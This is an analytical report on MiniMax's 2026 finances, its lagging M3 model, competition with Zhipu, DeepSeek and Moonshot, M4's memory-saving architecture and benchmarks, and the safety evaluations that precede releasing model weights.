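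M3 followed in June and also focused on programming and agents. Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (roughly, "No longer waiting for a super-app, MiniMax turns to selling tokens", 2026) reports that token use in July was 20 times January's and had grown much faster than the number of users. It argues that MiniMax no longer needed a hit app, because existing customers could multiply their use by handing more work to agents. But these customers can leave more easily than Talkie users, who would lose a familiar character. A developer who finds a better or cheaper model can redirect an agent's requests to it.

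### What $800 million of ARR means

On a call with investors in late August, Yan Junjie said that MiniMax's annualized recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $800 million that month. That is about $67 million a month, whereas MiniMax earned an average of $19 million a month in the first half of the year.

Rapid growth explains part of the gap. Huxiu reports that revenue in the second quarter was 81.8% higher than in the first, which implies about $41 million in the first quarter and $75 million in the second. That is an average of $25 million a month from April to June, and monthly sales would still have had to grow 2.7 times to reach August's level.

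Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)* notes an earlier announcement that ARR had passed $150 million by February, or $12.5 million a month. Actual revenue averaged nearly $14 million a month in the first quarter, so ARR was a fair guide to MiniMax's sales early in the year. This makes the August figure more believable.

Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) warns that annual recurring revenue (ARR) is not revenue already booked. Yicai gives no formula, so it is unclear what period MiniMax annualized or whether it included advertising. The word "recurring" also overstates how predictable the revenue was, because most customers had not committed to buying the same amount again. MiniMax booked 71% of its first-half revenue at the moment of sale, such as when a customer called the API or a user saw an advertisement, and only 29% over time, as with a subscription.

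Businesses accounted for about 80% of the August ARR, or roughly $53 million a month. If that is the open platform's revenue, its sales had grown about fifteenfold since the last quarter of 2025.

### More sales, larger losses

MiniMax reports a gross margin of 17.9% for the first half of 2026 and presents it as an improvement on 12.1% a year earlier. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, mostly computing. Compared with the previous six months, however, the margin almost halved while sales grew rapidly. It was 25.4% for the whole of 2025, which implies about 34% for the second half. The announcement does not divide gross profit between apps and the open platform, so it is impossible to tell which one lowered the margin.

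Unlike ordinary software, which costs little to supply to one more customer, a model uses chips and electricity for every token, so costs rise with sales unless each token becomes cheaper to produce. Yan told investors that M3.1, the next model, should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at its launch. He planned to pass on part of the saving through lower prices and thought the margin could still improve. At the first-half margin, MiniMax spends $82 for every $100 of sales. If that cost fell to $27 and the company halved its price, it would take in $50 and keep $23, a margin of about 45%. This assumes that all its costs fall as fast as M3.1's and that competitors do not force a larger price cut.

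Research, a much bigger expense, rose from $124.3 million to $296.9 million, two and a half times revenue, mainly because of cloud computing for training. Gross profit rose by $17 million, a tenth of the increase in research spending. The adjusted loss more than doubled to $293.0 million, already more than in all of 2025. The reported loss shrank from $402.2 million to $358.0 million, but only because the preferred-share item had almost disappeared.

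### Zhipu reaches the same business

In the first half of 2025 Zhipu was about the same size as MiniMax, with revenue of 191 million yuan (roughly $28 million), but it earned 84.8% of this from on-premise deployment. A year later the two companies were again close in size, and both mainly sold access to models over the internet.

| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $116.6m | $142m (954m yuan) |
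| Share from open platform | 63.4% | 86.5% |
| Gross margin | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | $296.9m | $317m (2.13bn yuan) |
| Adjusted loss | $293.0m | $292m (1.96bn yuan) |
| ARR in August | over $800m | $1.6bn |

Zhipu changed faster than MiniMax. Its open platform revenue rose from 29 million to 825 million yuan ($123 million), while on-premise revenue fell by a fifth to 129 million yuan ($19 million). Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) calls the change an inevitable result of better models. Early customers bought a tool that Zhipu had to adapt and install for each one. Once the GLM models could complete programming tasks on their own, developers were willing to pay for continuous use. Zhipu also chose to scale back its licensing business, and some on-premise customers moved to the API.

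Zhipu raised its prices while demand grew, reversing one feature of the 2024 price war. It charged 30% more for its programming subscription from February. By late August, it reported that its average API price had risen about 101% since the start of the year and that token use had grown more than fortyfold. Together, these figures imply an eightyfold increase in sales, but August's revenue was about 33 times the monthly average for the second half of 2025. Subscriptions may explain some of the difference, and so may the tokens Zhipu gave away while testing a new model. AIX财经 also points out that a change in the mix of models and customers can raise the average price without any change in the list price.

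Zhipu's newer business, its open platform, was less profitable per yuan of sales than its older on-premise work. The platform had gone from a small gross loss to a gross margin of 24.6%, helped by an 80% fall in the cost of producing each token since the beginning of the year. On-premise work still earned 37.9%, down from 59.1%. As the platform came to make up most of its sales, Zhipu's overall gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%. Its gross profit still grew by 156 million yuan, enough to cover 29% of the increase in its research spending. MiniMax's gross profit growth covered only 10% of its own increase.

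Zhipu calculates ARR by multiplying August's revenue by twelve, so its $1.6 billion implies about $133 million in that month, almost as much as in the whole first half. The figure covers only its model platform, and the nearest equivalent for MiniMax is the business share of its ARR, about $640 million. By that comparison, Zhipu's platform was roughly two and a half times as large. MiniMax's business was more varied, with over a third of its revenue coming from apps and most of its revenue coming from abroad.

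### The studios' lawsuit and the rules for companion apps

MiniMax's business with foreign consumers also led to a lawsuit. On 16 September 2025, American film studios including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company in a federal court in California over Hailuo AI. They accuse it of direct infringement, for creating and displaying videos and images of their characters, and of secondary infringement, for knowingly allowing users to make such content and profiting from it. The studios want damages and a court order to stop the infringement.

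MiniMax denies both charges. It argues that Hailuo AI produces a video only when a user asks for one, so the company does not make the deliberate choice that direct infringement requires. On the second charge, MiniMax says that Hailuo AI is a general-purpose tool with lawful uses and that the company gains no direct financial benefit from any infringement.

In its prospectus, MiniMax calculates a worst case of $75 million, based on the roughly 500 registered films and programmes listed in the complaint and the American maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. It expects a court to count fewer works, since many registrations feature the same characters, and calls a complete defeat "extremely remote". MiniMax could afford the $75 million, which is about 7% of the funds it had in September 2025 but more than four times what Hailuo AI earned in the first nine months of that year.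 A broad court order could do more lasting harm, though MiniMax expects any order to cover particular outputs and leave the service running.

The dispute was still unresolved in the interim accounts, which refer to several ongoing intellectual-property cases without naming the studios. MiniMax set aside no money for these cases. Its directors sounded less certain than in the prospectus, saying they could not predict their chances of winning or the possible damages.

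Talkie faces a different risk because it depends on app stores and on what regulators allow companion characters to do. The prospectus's summary of legal proceedings describes only the Hailuo AI case, but that does not rule out action by an app store or a regulator outside the courts. Gordon reported in April 2026 that the Chinese government was proposing rules for AI companion apps. Those rules would affect Xingye most directly, while Talkie must satisfy the authorities in each of its foreign markets.

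## MiniMax falls behind and returns with M4, June to December 2026

MiniMax's sales grew quickly in mid-2026, but its models fell behind those of its rivals. M3, released in June, was much weaker than the best Chinese models by October, when the company's shares dropped below their issue price. On 3 December MiniMax released M4, a much larger model that matched Moonshot's best in independent tests.

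### Why M3 disappointed

M3 looked respectable when it came out. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, placed it level with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Among the open models compared, only Zhipu's ranked higher.

In October Artificial Analysis introduced v5, a harder version of its index. The firm says 60% of it uses private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train their models on (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports a score of 32 for the leading models from Zhipu and DeepSeek that anyone could already download. M3 scored only 19, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

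| Developer | Score on index v4.1, June | Score on index v5, autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2: 51 | GLM-5.3: 32 |
| MiniMax | M3: 44 | M3: 19 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 44 | V4.1 Flash: 32 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |

Only the companies' rankings, not their scores, can be compared across the two versions. MiniMax fell partly because its three rivals had all released newer models by October. But M3 was also weak at the work MiniMax had built it for. It solved 2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, where an agent works through a computer's command line, and less than 1% in a scientific version of the test.

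Yan Junjie called M3 "very bad" at an event for business partners on 6 December, according to *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利* (陈, 2026), a National Business Daily report. He said this was because only one department had been working on language models, when the whole company should have been. MiniMax was also developing H3, a video model it released at the end of July.

After M3, Yan reorganized MiniMax around the single goal of making its models more intelligent. 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) dates this change to the five months before the company's partner day, or about July. Specialists in other fields, who had previously supplied data and tests, began to help improve the model itself. National Business Daily reported that in July Yan also stopped taking a salary and gave up a 4% shareholding to reward staff.

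Yan also said that MiniMax had begun designing M4 a year earlier, well before M3 came out, and had spent that year rebuilding about 80% of its computing infrastructure. The reorganization therefore cannot fully explain M4, but it probably gave more people and computing power to a project already under way.

Meanwhile, Yan said people had downloaded H3's weights more than 200 million times in four months, recently at a rate of 26 a second. Downloads bring in no money by themselves, but H3 kept MiniMax prominent among developers while its language models lagged. MiniMax's next language model, M3.1 Flash, came out only on 20 October, at a much lower price. It has 428 billion parameters, and MiniMax released its weights three days later, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

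### How the rivals moved ahead

Moonshot made the biggest jump in model size. Its Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and improved it with more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks. That base model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) argues that keeping the same base model suited Zhipu's business, because government and corporate customers who install a model themselves need one that fits their hardware. DeepSeek also wanted larger models, but designed them together with the Chinese hardware that would run them, and was reportedly looking into making its own chips.

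StepFun has no model in any of these comparisons. Caixin's Chinese site, 财新网, reported that in early December the company faced a lawsuit over its buyback of share options from former employees, for which it had set aside nearly 100 million yuan (about $15 million).

Moonshot's change of course is also relevant to a dispute about how Chinese developers had been catching up. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on the outputs of its Claude models, a technique known as distillation. Companies commonly train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, but the technique is contentious when the larger model belongs to a competitor that forbids it. Some American organizations attribute much of China's progress to "industrial" distillation, but 未尽研究 notes that the industry does not agree on this.

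Distillation can save a developer much of the cost of discovering how to solve a problem. It is less useful for overtaking the model that supplies the answers. A developer that relies on it may also neglect its own pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In K3's technical report, Moonshot described a related mistake. It had made quick gains by letting models reason for longer, and these hid its failure to expand pretraining enough. Moonshot made K3 larger to correct this.

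The new index gives some indirect evidence of how far the Chinese models had really caught up. The best open model was only 3 points behind the leader on the previous version, but 12 points behind on v5. The gap could have widened because models had learned to do well on public tests, whether or not they had learned from Claude, or because the new tasks were harder. The wider gap is therefore not evidence of distillation in particular.

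### Money and share prices

Larger models require more computing power, and MiniMax's main rivals had more money to buy it. 未尽研究 compared their finances in late August:

| Company | Approximate value | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $71bn | First outside round of about 50bn yuan ($7.4bn); seeking the same again and preparing to list |
| Zhipu | $67bn | Hong Kong listing in January; planning to raise 15bn yuan ($2.2bn) in Shanghai |
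| Moonshot | $50bn | About $7.5bn raised in 2026 |
| MiniMax | $15bn | Hong Kong listing in January; also planning a mainland listing |

According to widely circulated notes of a meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng hoped to spend the money from DeepSeek's first funding round within six months. That would be about $1.2 billion a month, roughly 25 times MiniMax's average monthly adjusted loss in the first half of the year.

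These valuations depended on sales the companies had yet to make. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot together had an ARR of just over $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese demand may be too small to close that gap. Even Alibaba, which rents computing power to many AI companies, had an ARR of only about $7.3 billion from AI products. Foreign customers therefore mattered to MiniMax's rivals too. Harvey, an American legal AI company, built on Kimi K3, and Moonshot wrote its own licence for the model to earn money from such uses.

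Investors valued Zhipu at about 42 times its August ARR and MiniMax at about 19 times. Zhipu's larger model platform, higher gross margin and better model scores in June and October may explain some of the difference, as may the legal and regulatory risks of MiniMax's apps. In late November, 财新网 reported that Apple had removed one of MiniMax's chat apps from its store for "pornographic content".

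MiniMax's shares closed their first day of trading in January at HK$345. By 22 October they had fallen below the issue price of HK$165, and at the start of December they traded at about HK$111. On 3 December they rose 19% to HK$132.6, as 刘 (2026) reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. That valued the company at HK$46.7 billion, or about $6 billion. MiniMax announced M4 only that evening. The next day its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), which took them to about HK$196, still little more than half their first-day close.

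### How M4 saves fast memory

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token, and accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. The main obstacle to running such a model in China was a shortage of fast memory. A model keeps keys and values for reuse in a KV cache, which grows with every step an agent takes. The cache normally sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to the chip's processors, and Chinese chips have relatively little HBM. When the HBM is full, the chip cannot take on another user.

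MiniMax addressed this in two ways. The first is a form of sparse attention called MSA2, in which each token attends to only a small part of the earlier text. 박 (2026), in *MiniMax M4 출시*, a summary of MiniMax's technical report, explains how it works:

1. The model divides the earlier text into blocks of 16 tokens.
2. A small index gives each block a score for its relevance to the current token.
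3. The model picks 128 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, and applies ordinary attention to those alone.

MiniMax's earlier sparse attention also selected 2,048 tokens, but in blocks of 128, so a single relevant sentence brought in a lot of irrelevant text. Smaller blocks let the model draw on facts from many more places. MiniMax had abandoned lightning attention because it was poor at combining scattered facts. Unlike lightning attention, MSA2 keeps every token and can return to any of them later, though it can still fail if its index misses an important block.

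MSA2 also makes the cache smaller. Each token needs one list of 256 numbers per layer, and that list serves as both key and value. At one byte per number, M4's 68 layers need about 17 kilobytes for a token and 17 gigabytes for a million tokens. The earlier design needed four times as much. For each new token, the model reads only 2,048 earlier ones, or about 36 megabytes of the cache.

The model reads so little of the cache at a time that most of it does not have to be in fast memory. MiniMax's second innovation, MFlashKV, moves the bulk of the cache to solid-state drives, which are much cheaper but much slower, and keeps the index and the most-used blocks in HBM. To hide the delay, the model chooses the blocks for each layer two layers in advance, so the drive can fetch them while the chip is still calculating. A block of 16 tokens takes up 4,096 bytes, the size of one page on the drive.

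MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the HBM and 13% of the computing power. At 100 tokens a second per user, one Huawei chip produces 1,589 tokens a second, enough for about 16 users at once. Based on the Kimi figure, one GB300 could serve about five.

This comparison is between different models as well as different chips, and MiniMax took the Nvidia figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Above about 130 tokens a second per user, M4 on the Huawei chip loses its advantage and falls behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 on Nvidia's. Outsiders can't check MiniMax's own measurements until they have the weights.

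M4's prices reflect these savings. MiniMax charges foreign customers $0.80 per million new input tokens, $0.05 per million cached input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. If an agent sends the model 2.55 million tokens over 50 steps, and only 100,000 of them are new, the input costs 20 cents, 8 for the new tokens and 12 for the cached ones. At Zhipu's June prices for GLM-5.2, $1.40 per million new tokens and $0.26 per million cached tokens, the same input would cost 78 cents.

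### How MiniMax trained M4, and on which chips

MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20% of M4's pretraining compute on reinforcement learning. It trained separate specialist models in 28 fields and merged them into one. 凤凰网 describes part of the merging as distillation from several teachers, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' assessments of them. Early versions of M4 also helped to prepare data and monitor training, which used about 15% of the compute for research on the later stages of training.

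News reports disagree about whether MiniMax used Chinese chips in the training. 刘 wrote that MiniMax had made full use of them to train a model of this size, but 张 (2026) wrote in *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* that they were used only to run the finished model.

The launch post supports a position between the two. MiniMax names the Huawei chip and the Zhenwu M890, from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, when explaining how it runs the model efficiently. For pretraining, it mentions only "multiple chip platforms". It also credits the throughput on Huawei's chip with making large-scale reinforcement learning affordable. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write huge numbers of trial answers, which is the same kind of work as serving customers. Chinese chips therefore probably contributed to that stage, but the post gives no evidence that they were used for pretraining.

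### M4 against Kimi K3.1 Pro

Yan called M4 probably the best model in China. Artificial Analysis's tests, as reported by IT之家, have it sharing first place with Kimi K3.1 Pro among the Chinese models compared:

| Test | M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | 47 | 47 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 33% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 56% | 68% |
| Average cost per index task | $1.74 | $3.68 |

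FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change to it. M4 also beat Zhipu's newer GLM-5.4 (28%) and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max (26%). Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench suggests that it is more reliable as an agent on long command-line jobs. Both models were well behind Claude Opus 5.5, which had led the index in October with 58.

M4 does better in MiniMax's own technical report, where it comes first among open models on 27 of 30 benchmarks and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. 박 points out that some of these comparisons are uneven. On one coding benchmark, an automatic grader scored M4, while people had voted on its competitors. MiniMax's own M3.1 Flash graded two of the finance tests. The report also shows M4 trailing the best American models, with 44.0 against 73.3 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects.

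The most striking demonstration also comes from MiniMax itself. The company gave M4 an empty folder and 24 hours to build a web browser without existing browser engines. M4 wrote about 120,000 lines of code and made more than 4,000 tool calls. The Russian technology site SecurityLab (2026) reports that the browser scored 100 out of 100 on Acid3, a test of web standards, but cautions that this does not make it ready for everyday use.

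Mo (2026), in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, tested M4 before its release on self-chosen tasks. M4 built an interactive stadium with nearly 50,000 seats in an hour and a half, while another Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours. M4 did less well at modelling human faces, and Mo rated it below Google's Gemini 4 for office and research work. These were single trials, so the results are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

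Some users complained that M4 was expensive, despite its low price per token. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* helps explain why. The model wrote 143 million tokens to complete the index, twice the median for comparable models, and read about 97 tokens for every one it wrote. Yan's answer was a better "harness", the software that gives an agent its tools and decides what text to send to the model. MiniMax plans to publish it so customers can do the same work with less computing.

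### Safety tests and the release of the weights

Customers could use M4 immediately through MiniMax's API but could not download it. Mo wrote that the weights would follow in a few weeks, while 박 found no date. The two accounts are compatible because TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that MiniMax intends to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it only hopes to complete within weeks. MiniMax therefore began selling access to M4 before those evaluations were finished.

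After M4 showed dangerous hacking abilities in tests, MiniMax limited some of them in the public version, SecurityLab reports. TrustList, a software directory, adds in *MiniMax M4* that approved security researchers will get a separate edition.

*Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that in July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Moonshot was due to release the weights four days later. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can fix it or block the customers who exploit it, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. By early December DeepSeek, too, had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model.
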